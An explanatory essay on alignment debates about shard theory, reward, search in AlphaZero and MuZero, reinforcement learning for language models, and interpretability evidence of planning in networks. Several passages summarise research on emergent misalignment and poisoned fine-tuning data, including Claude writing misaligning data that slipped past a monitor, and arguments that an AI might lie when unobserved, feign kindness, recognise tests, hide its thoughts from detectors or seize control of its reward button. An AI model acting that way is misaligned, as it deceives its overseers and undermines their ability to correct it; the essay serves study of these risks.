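Pope's picture of the brain comes from shard theory, an account of human values with lessons for AI that Pope, Turner and colleagues developed in *Shard Theory* (2022). A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts because it led to reward in similar ones. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and over time the person acquires something like a friendship shard.

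If AI systems develop the same way, they will have many such influences and no single objective. The introduction to Pope's 2023 episode of AXRP described the alternatives as "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The second would fit Thorstad's point about robbing a bank, because a system with many values has some that count against the robbery.

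Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, sets out the claim about reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each action $a_t$ changes the policy's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g),$$

where $R$ is the reward that followed and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. $R$ only scales the adjustment, and the policy may never receive any information about it.

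Turner imagines people training a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever produced the tidying, such as noticing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot might later learn that the button causes these changes, but that wouldn't give it a reason to press the button itself, because training strengthened its decisions about rubbish, not about reward. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it would reliably skip the task and take the reward rather than do the task for no reward. He doesn't expect most trained systems to meet that definition.

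He also answers the objection that training selects for high reward and so must produce systems that seek reward. He replies that if the goal in a maze is also the only red object there, training selects as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal. This is a good reply, but it gives developers no assurance that the system will learn the task they meant.

A system can also pick up bad habits from reward without caring about reward. In the earlier example, a lie gained 5 points but lost 100 if people caught it. With a 2% chance of being caught, a lie earns 3 points on average, so training will tend to strengthen lying if the system ever tries it. The system could end up with a habit of lying when nobody is likely to notice. On Turner's argument, a system that never lied during training would have no such habit for the reward to strengthen.

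Turner admits several limits. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to methods that learn a policy directly, without a world model. He agrees that AIXI would maximise reward, though he considers it irrelevant to real systems. He hadn't yet analysed language models that get reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. He also thought that training a system on very different tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, might strengthen its thoughts about reward, because the tasks have reward in common. Today's language models are trained on a similarly varied mix of tasks.

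Shard theory is also closer to Shapira's picture than one might expect. Turner argues that the tidying robot would avoid pressing the button because doing so would change its values and leave rubbish on the floor, an instance of instrumental convergence. Pope says in a footnote that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. He calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

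### Could anything count against the data account?

Shapira complained that whatever insight a person has, "you can probably find some data that it's connected to". Pope offered Einstein's special relativity as a test. Einstein already knew what physical laws tend to look like and the principle that they should be the same for observers in steady motion. Shapira thought Einstein had insisted on a few constraints and then worked out which mathematics would satisfy them. He said a pamphlet of such intuitions could lead to a long series of breakthroughs. Pope answered that it takes a lot of data to know which constraints to insist on.

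When Shapira said that language models really reason, Pope replied that they also "vacuum up reasoning and interpolate across reasoning patterns". If general principles and ways of reasoning count as data, no discovery could show that a system had gone beyond its data. One of Millidge's readers made the same complaint, saying that on this view everything is "just" a data problem. For example, if developers had a dataset showing exactly how a superintelligence should solve alignment, they could train a system to copy it.

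The account is more informative when people use it to make forecasts. In 2023 Pope predicted that within five years AI would be something like the best programmer in every language, because there is plenty of code to learn from, but that it probably wouldn't be able to clone a strawberry. Either prediction could have turned out wrong. A new mathematical proof is harder to use as a test. Mathematicians have published a vast number of proofs, but not the one the system is looking for, so the account could explain either success or failure unless someone has said beforehand how far a new proof could differ from the published ones.

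Researchers can also test this account in a model, though not in Einstein, by changing the data and training again. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies models that give harmful answers in general after training on bad advice in one area. It uses training data attribution, which estimates how much each example affects a model's behaviour. Training on one 5% of the bad examples produced harmful answers up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% produced them only 20% of the time. A similar experiment could test whether particular data taught a model an ability. If developers retrain the model without any of that data and it still has the ability, that explanation is wrong.

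Such tests have to consider examples together. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating at programming tests, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. With that instruction present, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like the untrained model. When they mixed in clean examples without the instruction, so that only a fifth of the data was bad, the rate rose to 16%. A behavior can therefore come from a dataset as a whole and not from any single part of it.

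### Can a learned function contain a search?

Millidge's conclusions about safety assume that a learned function doesn't plan, but some are designed to. Amos calls a model semi-amortised if it uses the objective while it runs, for example by starting with a learned first guess and improving it step by step. In theory, such a model can contain any method of solving the original problem.

Training could also produce a planner that searches without anyone designing it to, because the best way to match the recorded solutions to some problems may be to solve the problems. Millidge thought this was possible but difficult in the networks of the time, because each pass through a network has a fixed number of steps and can't easily explore branches. One reader replied that nobody knows what structure a search requires, and that such networks can compute a very large range of functions. Another warned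 that purposeful behaviour might come from a large stock of learned rules rather than a search.

Millidge also saw that a planner could form across several passes, since a language model reads its own earlier output. A network with 100 layers takes 100 sequential steps to produce each token. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the computation can be a million steps long. Developers now train models to use this longer computation. Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a talk by the AI researcher Noam Brown, compares the gains from such reasoning to those that search brought in poker and Go. The fixed length of a single pass is therefore a much weaker protection against planners forming than it was when Millidge wrote. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks actually plan internally.

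If a learned function contains a planner, extra computing time can change its output as much as it can change a direct optimiser's. The training data would still influence what the planner aimed at, as Pope says, but would no longer keep its plans close to the recorded ones.

### Harm from data that look harmless

Pope's hope for readable feedback also requires that people can tell from the data what a system will learn. They often can't when fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In the best-known case, called emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in areas that have nothing to do with that task. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have produced emergent misalignment in many kinds of model, sometimes with harmless or unrelated data.

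In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would make a small model misaligned but pass an automatic monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. Claude could practise against the monitor, so the result shows that such data exist, but not how often developers would come across them by chance.

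In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 examples of advice to keep or share data in situations where that is good practice, such as saving research data so that others can repeat a study. The share of misaligned answers to questions about sensitive data, such as the records of a mobile app's users, rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%, depending on the model. Training on examples of choosing farm animals by sex had a larger effect on questions about fairness between men and women, raising the share of misaligned answers from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%.

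Rewording the questions reduced the effect on privacy but didn't remove it. Bakman and colleagues found that the models represented the two kinds of question similarly, so training on one kind also changed how the models responded to the other. They had built their datasets to be easy to confuse, but they also found the effect in Dolly, an existing public dataset.

Much of this is compatible with Pope's view, because the behaviour came from the data and the models gave bad advice without showing any sign of pursuing a goal. The AI researcher Owain Evans, in an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised the possibility that good behaviour spreads in the same way. But a person who checked the examples one by one would have approved nearly all of them, and Bakman and colleagues conclude that a model's alignment is difficult to predict by inspecting its training data alone.

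More data can fix the problem if it consists of good examples from the affected area. Those examples reliably reduced the privacy failures, while adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not. Developers have to know which area is affected to choose the right examples, but scores on the general alignment tests barely changed.

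## How training combines imitation, reward and search

In those experiments, people or language models wrote the training examples. A system can also produce its own examples by searching for good answers, and then learn to reproduce them. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero learn this way, so they combine direct and amortised optimisation. Shapira and Pope drew opposite lessons from them.

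### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of a game, a network with random parameters and no human games. They trained separate copies for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). For any position $s$, the network outputs

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

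where $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and $v$ is an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

AlphaZero could simply play the move with the highest probability. Instead it looks ahead first, running 800 simulations before each move in training. A simulation starts from the current position and follows the moves that maximise

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

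$P$ is the network's probability for move $a$, $N$ is the number of times earlier simulations tried the move, and $Q$ is the average value of the positions they reached through it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates $Q$ for every move that led there. The program tries moves with a high $P$ early, but keeps trying them only if they lead to good positions.

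Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 10%, but the second turns out to lead to much better positions. By the end, perhaps 600 of the 800 simulations have gone through the second move and 120 through the first. The program turns these counts into new probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, here 75% and 15%, and picks its move from them. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

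$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the value estimate towards the actual result $z$, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. Next time, the network will favour the second move immediately, and the simulations can look further ahead from there. So the tree search is a direct optimiser, the network amortises its results, and each improvement in the network improves the next search. Millidge's main difficulty with amortised optimisation is where to get solved examples, and here the search supplies them.

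AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* measured how much search contributes to the strength of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. It used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone rated 3,055, slightly below the program that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, it rated 5,185, far above the 3,739 of the program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

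They also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human players. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within its first 24 hours of training.

### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero needs the game's rules to compute which position follows a move, whereas MuZero learns its own model of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three learned functions. The first turns what the program observes into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third gives the move probabilities and the value, as AlphaZero's network does. Training runs the model five steps ahead and compares its predictions with what happened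 in the real game.

MuZero's model only has to predict rewards, values and good moves, so its hidden states don't need to resemble a board or include details that don't help with those predictions. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games.

In Go, MuZero searched as well with its learned model as with the true rules, even at ten seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search barely helped beyond about 100 simulations, and the network played well with almost no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that, during training, the network had absorbed the benefits of search.

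In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed parts of MuZero's planning on eight tasks to test how planning contributes to performance. They scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the full program. A version that looked only one step ahead, and only while learning, had a median score of 46.7%. Using a deeper search to produce the training targets raised the median to 68.5%, and using the deeper search only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7%. They concluded that planning helps most by improving learning. Planning alone didn't make the programs good at unfamiliar mazes.

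A planner is most useful when it can evaluate a course of action it has never tried. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Planning clearly improved play, but the learned model's forecasts got worse as the policy it was evaluating moved further from the one that had gathered its data. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its network's probabilities keep the search close to familiar moves, where the forecasts are better. A search without that restraint would tend to pick plans that the model overrates.

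### Is self-play training data?

Shapira saw a worrying trend in these programs. AlphaZero learned without human games, and MuZero then learned without being given the rules. He thought optimisers were keeping their power as their domains grew, and that eventually "the domain will expand to be the whole universe".

Pope answered that any progress in AI would widen the range of things AI can do. He thought the important question for alignment was how the programs learn. Self-play produces games with scores, and training makes the program more likely to repeat its behaviour in high-scoring games. "It is imitating its past successes," he said. Shapira replied that the games a program has played cover a minuscule share of the situations it can meet. Pope guessed that MuZero had played 30 million games, which Shapira said was worth thinking about.

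Pope's description fits simple reinforcement learning better than it fits these programs. In AlphaZero's training formula, the result of the game, $z$, affects only the value estimate. The move probabilities are trained to match the search's results, whether the program went on to win or lose. AlphaZero therefore imitates a planner that searches for ways to win. The "known good" moves can include ones that people did not know were good. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professional Go players use, then came to prefer variations that no professional had known.

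Pope and Shapira can both be right about board games. If Pope is right, a program should become strong where it has practised and received scores, and be weaker elsewhere. The results of He and Hamrick and their colleagues fit this. If Shapira is right, removing human data should also remove the limit that human skill places on a program, and the victory over the network that imitated experts fits that.

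Pope and Shapira differ more about domains where practice is slow. A computer can finish millions of games in a day, and the rules decide who won, but nobody can found millions of companies to see which survive. Pope would expect slow progress in such domains. For Shapira's trend to continue in them, a system would need either a world model good enough to practise in or skills that transfer from other domains. MuZero gives little support to the first possibility, because it kept practising in the real game and its model was unreliable for unfamiliar behaviour.

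### Reward and reasoning in language models

Near the end of the debate, Pope asked whether self-play by language models would lead towards the optimiser Shapira feared, and Shapira had no ready answer. Language models are now trained with something related to self-play. After pretraining a model on text, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, and reward correct solutions. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The program may compare an answer with the known one, run tests on code or verify a proof. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these automatic checks as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026.

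Training can teach a model ways of reasoning that the reward doesn't specify. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, received one reward for a correct final answer and another for the right format, but none for the reasoning in between. It still learned to check its own work and reconsider.

The usual training method, described in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares several attempts at the same problem. If $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ is the average for the group, training changes the probability of attempt $i$ in proportion to

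$$A_i = r_i - \bar r,$$

apart from a rescaling. If two of sixteen attempts are correct, the average is 0.125. Each correct attempt gets 0.875 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.125 and becomes less likely. If all sixteen are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Pope's phrase about imitating past successes suits standard RLVR well, because the language model learns from those of its own attempts that happened to go better. AlphaZero instead learns from a search that usually finds better moves than its network would alone.

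A trained model can also search while someone is using it. The stages differ in what they compare and how they score it:

| Stage | Alternatives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | settings of the network's parameters | how well they predict human text |
| RLVR | complete attempts at a practice problem | an automatic check |
| Long reasoning | approaches to the user's problem, one after another | mostly the model's own judgement |
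| Best-of-N | several finished answers to the user's problem | a separate scoring rule |

Pretraining searches for parameters rather than actions, so the resulting model may not search. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also changes parameters, but its score depends on whether a whole attempt worked. In long reasoning, the model may try one approach, notice a mistake and start another. This is closer to Shapira's goal-to-action search, because the alternatives are ways of solving a new problem. But the model generates them from habits it learned in pretraining and RLVR, and it can misjudge which is working.

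### Byrnes's two sources of ability

Byrnes thinks this mixture can't continue indefinitely without becoming dangerous. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he notes that an AI acting at random could never found and run innovative companies for years. It needs some way to find actions that work, and he knows of only two that succeed in practice. One is consequentialism, in which reinforcement learning or planning selects actions for their results. The other is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does that.

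He argues that language models get nearly all their ability from imitation. A model that predicts the next word can output that word with no further step. People can't imitate so directly, because they can hear a word without knowing how to move their throats to say it.

Byrnes therefore sees two possibilities. If language models remain mainly imitative, they will never get far beyond human data, and somebody will eventually build superintelligence by another method that relies on consequentialism. If developers do get language models far beyond human data, they will have done it by adding consequentialism. Byrnes considers the first more likely but says it hardly matters which happens, because either way the result is ruthless by default, for the reasons he gives about extreme objectives.

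He counts an AI as superintelligent only if it can make centuries' worth of discoveries without human input, as people have done since the Stone Age. An AI could fall well short of that standard and still be very powerful.

Several readers doubted that there are only two sources. One suggested letting a model think at length and training it on its best conclusions, or building ordinary programs that call language models at many points. Byrnes replied that a model trained on its own conclusions would also learn its mistakes, and its later conclusions would build on them. He thought a program built around existing models would fail because a whole new field of knowledge can't be kept in notes outside the network.

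AlphaZero supports the first of these replies, since the results of real games correct its value estimates. But feedback can correct a system's errors without rewarding it for getting things done. Another reader pointed out that people learn a lot from random observations that surprise them. A system that predicts the tides can reliably find its errors by comparing its forecasts with the sea, and this gives it no reason to change the tides. It would still need some way to decide which observations to make, and Byrnes could say that this brings consequentialism back in.

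Imitation might also achieve more than Byrnes allows. One reader argued that people invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people could invent things too. Byrnes replied that language models lack people's open-ended way of learning. The reader objected that this is a failure of current models to imitate people, and doesn't show that imitation itself has a limit. Byrnes answered with the example of Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. He said a language model can imitate Joe before and after that month, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to apply it to a subject that nobody has invented.

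The objection with the most practical consequences is that human-like goals might survive further training. Byrnes told the commenter who first raised this that he expects new lessons to dilute those goals. Another reader thought it more than 50% likely that training a model's character, and continuing to do so, would keep it nice. Suppose each round of training adds as much new data as the original set contained. After 99 further rounds, the original data make up 1% of the total. But if developers make character examples 5% of every new round, their share of the total never falls far below 5%. The reader added that a model could judge new lessons by the values it already has, as people do.

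Maintaining the share of good examples in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour when other behaviour is rewarded more. Byrnes argued that a ruthless system can copy whatever a kind one does whenever kindness is rewarded, so selecting systems by their results gives kind ones no advantage. A commenter replied that pretending takes effort, that people are good at reading each other, and that developers can examine an AI's internals and test it in many situations. Byrnes thought that keeping track of both the pretence and the truth is easy, since people do this whenever they switch between talking about a television character and the actor. He also expected that a clever AI would recognise tests, and that training it against a detector would teach it to hide its thoughts.

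When asked what would change his mind, Byrnes described three results that might at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only RLVR and got an AI that was not ruthless. He would probably be confused if an AI was still not ruthless after so much RLVR that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. And he might be confused if reinforcement learning produced answers that the original model had practically no chance of giving, however anyone sampled from it. Researchers have tested part of this third result.

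### How much reinforcement learning adds

The usual test compares a model before and after RLVR, giving both versions $k$ attempts at each problem. The score, pass@$k$, is the share of problems that a version solves at least once.

Suppose the original model solves each of ten problems on 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 54%. With a hundred independent attempts per problem, the average share of problems solved at least once falls from 99% to 60%. Training has made the model much more reliable but reduced the number of problems it can solve at all.

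*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of several sizes before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts, up to 1,024 on one set of hard mathematics problems. The original models could already produce most of the trained models' solutions. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, however, did expand the range of problems it could solve.

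Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, recovered much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without using it. They used a random search that repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep versions to which the original model assigns a higher probability. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On a standard set of mathematics problems, this raised one seven-billion-parameter model's score from about 50% to 75%, compared with 79% after reinforcement learning. On a programming test, the search scored 57% and reinforcement learning 54%. The method requires no training and does not need to be given correct answers, but it uses several times as much computation per question.

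Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, adjusted a base model's internal activity to trigger particular reasoning steps, such as checking a result. In the best case, this closed 91% of the performance gap between the base model and a reasoning model while affecting only 12% of the tokens. The reasoning model still determined when to trigger each step, so the experiment suggests that its extra training had taught it when to use abilities the base model already had.

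In an interview with Shapira, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Byrnes said that the answer a model gives on its first try after reinforcement learning is usually among a thousand attempts by the original model. Picking one answer in a thousand takes about ten bits of optimisation, whereas he estimates that pretraining supplies hundreds or thousands. He also argued that comparing the stages by how much computation they use is misleading, because pretraining corrects the model's prediction at every word of a page of human text, while a long attempt at a problem may yield only one bit of feedback on whether the answer was right.

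If ten bits were the limit, it would also limit the danger. Suppose no answer becomes more than a thousand times as likely as before. A model that originally gave a harmful answer once in a billion attempts would then give one at most once in a million. Quantilising limits danger in the same way and has the same drawback, because a useful answer that the original model would give once in a trillion attempts would still appear at most once in a billion.

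But small gains on each step can add up to a large gain over a long task. If a task has twenty steps and the original model gets each right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. A trained model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. The gain is about one bit per step, or nearly twenty bits for the whole task. Tests on short problems can therefore miss much of what reinforcement learning adds to agents that work for hours. The limit on harm from these agents also loosens as the gains add up.

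Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that their trained model solved some tasks on which the original failed however many attempts it had. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and they trained it for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They also kept it from drifting too far from a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with a newer version. First-attempt scores rose by roughly 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles.

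The largest gains came on tasks where the original model was weakest, and on some mathematics tasks training still narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so ProRL didn't test reinforcement learning added to plain pretraining. Even so, it is direct evidence against a fixed ceiling. Most of the studies on both sides used small, open models, and Byrnes admits that work from outside the leading companies may not reflect their best methods.

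*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Standard RLVR can't learn from problems the model never solves, which are exactly the problems at the edge of its ability. The paper argues that training therefore needs some outside structure, such as a curriculum that prepares the model for harder problems.

Suppose a problem requires two skills, and the model manages each 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, so a group of sixteen attempts contains a success 0.16% of the time. If developers first set problems that need just one of the skills, a group contains a success 15% of the time, and the model can learn. Once it manages each skill half the time, it solves the original problem on a quarter of its attempts. This is a gain of about eleven bits, and another round of training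 could start from there.

AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, so its opponent is always as strong as it is and the games stay informative. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as a model improves, so someone has to keep supplying harder ones.

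## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

Two networks can play a game equally well but work differently inside, one by comparing plans and the other by applying many learned patterns. In the 2023 debate, the participants called the first kind of structure neat and the second scruffy. Shapira expected the neat kind. He said that reasoning has "a platonic structure" with only a few correct variations, so any training method that works must be building something equivalent to it. Pope answered that the number of correct ways to reason matters little, because the data still determine what a model uses reasoning for, what it reasons well about, and which approach it takes in which context.

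Wentworth has argued for the neat side that training should tend to produce a search, because a search with a simple objective can encode good behaviour much more compactly than a long list of habits for particular situations. Another commenter agreed, but only for systems trained on a huge variety of tasks, and expected a system trained on one narrow task to end up with the list of habits. If that commenter is right, a network trained on a single game is one of the less likely places to find a search.

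In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans and scores them by an objective represented inside it. Training selects the network for its reward, but the network's own objective may be a different one that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. Developers would have to look inside the network to notice the difference.

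### Chess in a single pass

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess with no programmed search. They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in ten million online games, then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move once and chooses the one with the highest rating. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, about the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data, so memory can't explain the result.

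The network compares the available moves, but Ruoss and colleagues didn't look inside it to see whether it also compares what could follow each one. When several moves all look certain to win, it sometimes switches from one winning line to another and fails to finish the game, which one wouldn't expect from a player with a plan.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of a network of similar strength. They used Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, with its tree search switched off. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, because those were the most likely to require look-ahead.

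Leela stores separate activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a copy with one small change, such as an extra piece, and then transplanted the activity for one square from the second run into the first. If the transplant spoils the answer, the square held information that the network needed. The square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. In layer 10 of 15, transplanting its activity reduced the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the 61 unrelated squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

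They also trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activity. It identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters. This control matters because a probe can sometimes compute an answer that the network itself has not.

So Leela looks ahead in at least some difficult positions. But it learned to match the results of an earlier version's tree search, so Pope could reasonably say that the network picked up planning from data that a planner had produced.

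### Plans without a planner in the data

Pope would find this harder to say about Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The networks in these experiments learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no programmed search, no built-in model of the game and no examples from a planner.

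In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the player would later step onto each square, and from which direction. The probes also predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. They became more accurate when the network had to stand still for five steps before acting.

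To check that the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, where the network normally took the short one. They then changed its activity to represent the short path as one it would never use and the long path as the one it would take. The network solved the level by the long path 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. Changes of the same size based on random probes succeeded about 30% of the time. In another 200 levels, they got the network to push a box the long way round 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for the random changes.

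Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict the network's box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also noticed that the network sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push. Its plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times, so the circling seems to give it time for more computation, although nobody designed it to do this.

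These results count against the idea that training on one game can only produce a list of habits. They give much less support to Shapira's stronger claim that all successful training finds the same correct structure. The Sokoban network extends routes from both ends across a grid, while Leela passes information between squares linked by possible piece moves. Both networks look ahead, but each does so in a way specific to its game.

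### Do the networks compare plans?

Looking ahead along one line of play isn't search, which also involves comparing that line with others. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela makes such comparisons. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a great deal with the position.

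Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network doesn't search. They couldn't find a stored value for each plan, and the levels where extra thinking time helped most weren't the ones where a standard search program has the most work to do. A year later, much of the same team analyzed the network in more detail and reversed that conclusion.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, each represent movement in certain directions. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased what 37 randomly chosen path channels had stored, which still reduced the share by 41.3%.

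The channels build a route one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can take over. If a box has two possible routes, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that the network compares alternative routes, at least for a single box.

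Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. It fits most of the definition, but its objective is hard to separate from the rest of the network. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, yet the channels don't record how long a route is. Short routes tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner, so the network can favour them without storing a score that penalises long ones.

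### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models are closer to the systems that Shapira and Pope argued about. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended with "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for the second line before it began writing that line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

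Several studies in 2026 looked for the same thing in open models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. The probes predicted the coming rhyme better from the end of the first line than from positions within the second, which suggests that the models prepare the rhyme at the line break. Smaller models in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families did not show this pattern. *What's the plan?* (2026) used other measures and found some planning even in the smallest models it considered, though less than in large ones. Training models to follow instructions also increased planning.

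*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a limit to this planning. In Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the internal representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line often made the second line end with the new rhyme. But planning to end a line with "rabbit" also involves choosing words that lead up to it. To test whether the models did this, the researchers kept the words that a model had written before the new rhyme, removed the intervention and let the model finish the line. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The figure is somewhat inflated because they tested only examples that the models had rhymed successfully, but it suggests that those words had done little to prepare for the new ending.

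In 2023 Pope told an audience member that sudden changes in a network's internal workings are most pronounced in very small models. The rhyme studies compare models of different sizes, not stages in one model's training, so they don't contradict this. They suggest that this kind of planning is more common in larger models.

### Planning beyond the training domain

A general planner would have to work on problems unlike those that produced it. The Sokoban network meets a modest version of this requirement. It trained on 10-by-10 boards, and after Taufeeque's team replaced its final layers with probes, it solved a 13-by-17 level. In the later study they multiplied the strength of the route-extending connections by 1.4, and it solved a 40-by-40 level. But the larger levels had the same rules as the training boards, and the connections that extend a route encode facts that wouldn't help with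 choosing a courier, such as that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár did a similar test with a chess network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). They trained the network to copy Stockfish's best moves, after removing from the training data every position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far end and becomes another piece, such as a position with three white queens. The network still made legal moves in at least 97% of these unfamiliar positions. On puzzles, it matched Stockfish's first choice 70.5% of the time in familiar positions and 67.7% in unfamiliar ones. In ordinary game positions the drop was larger, from 56% to about 30%.

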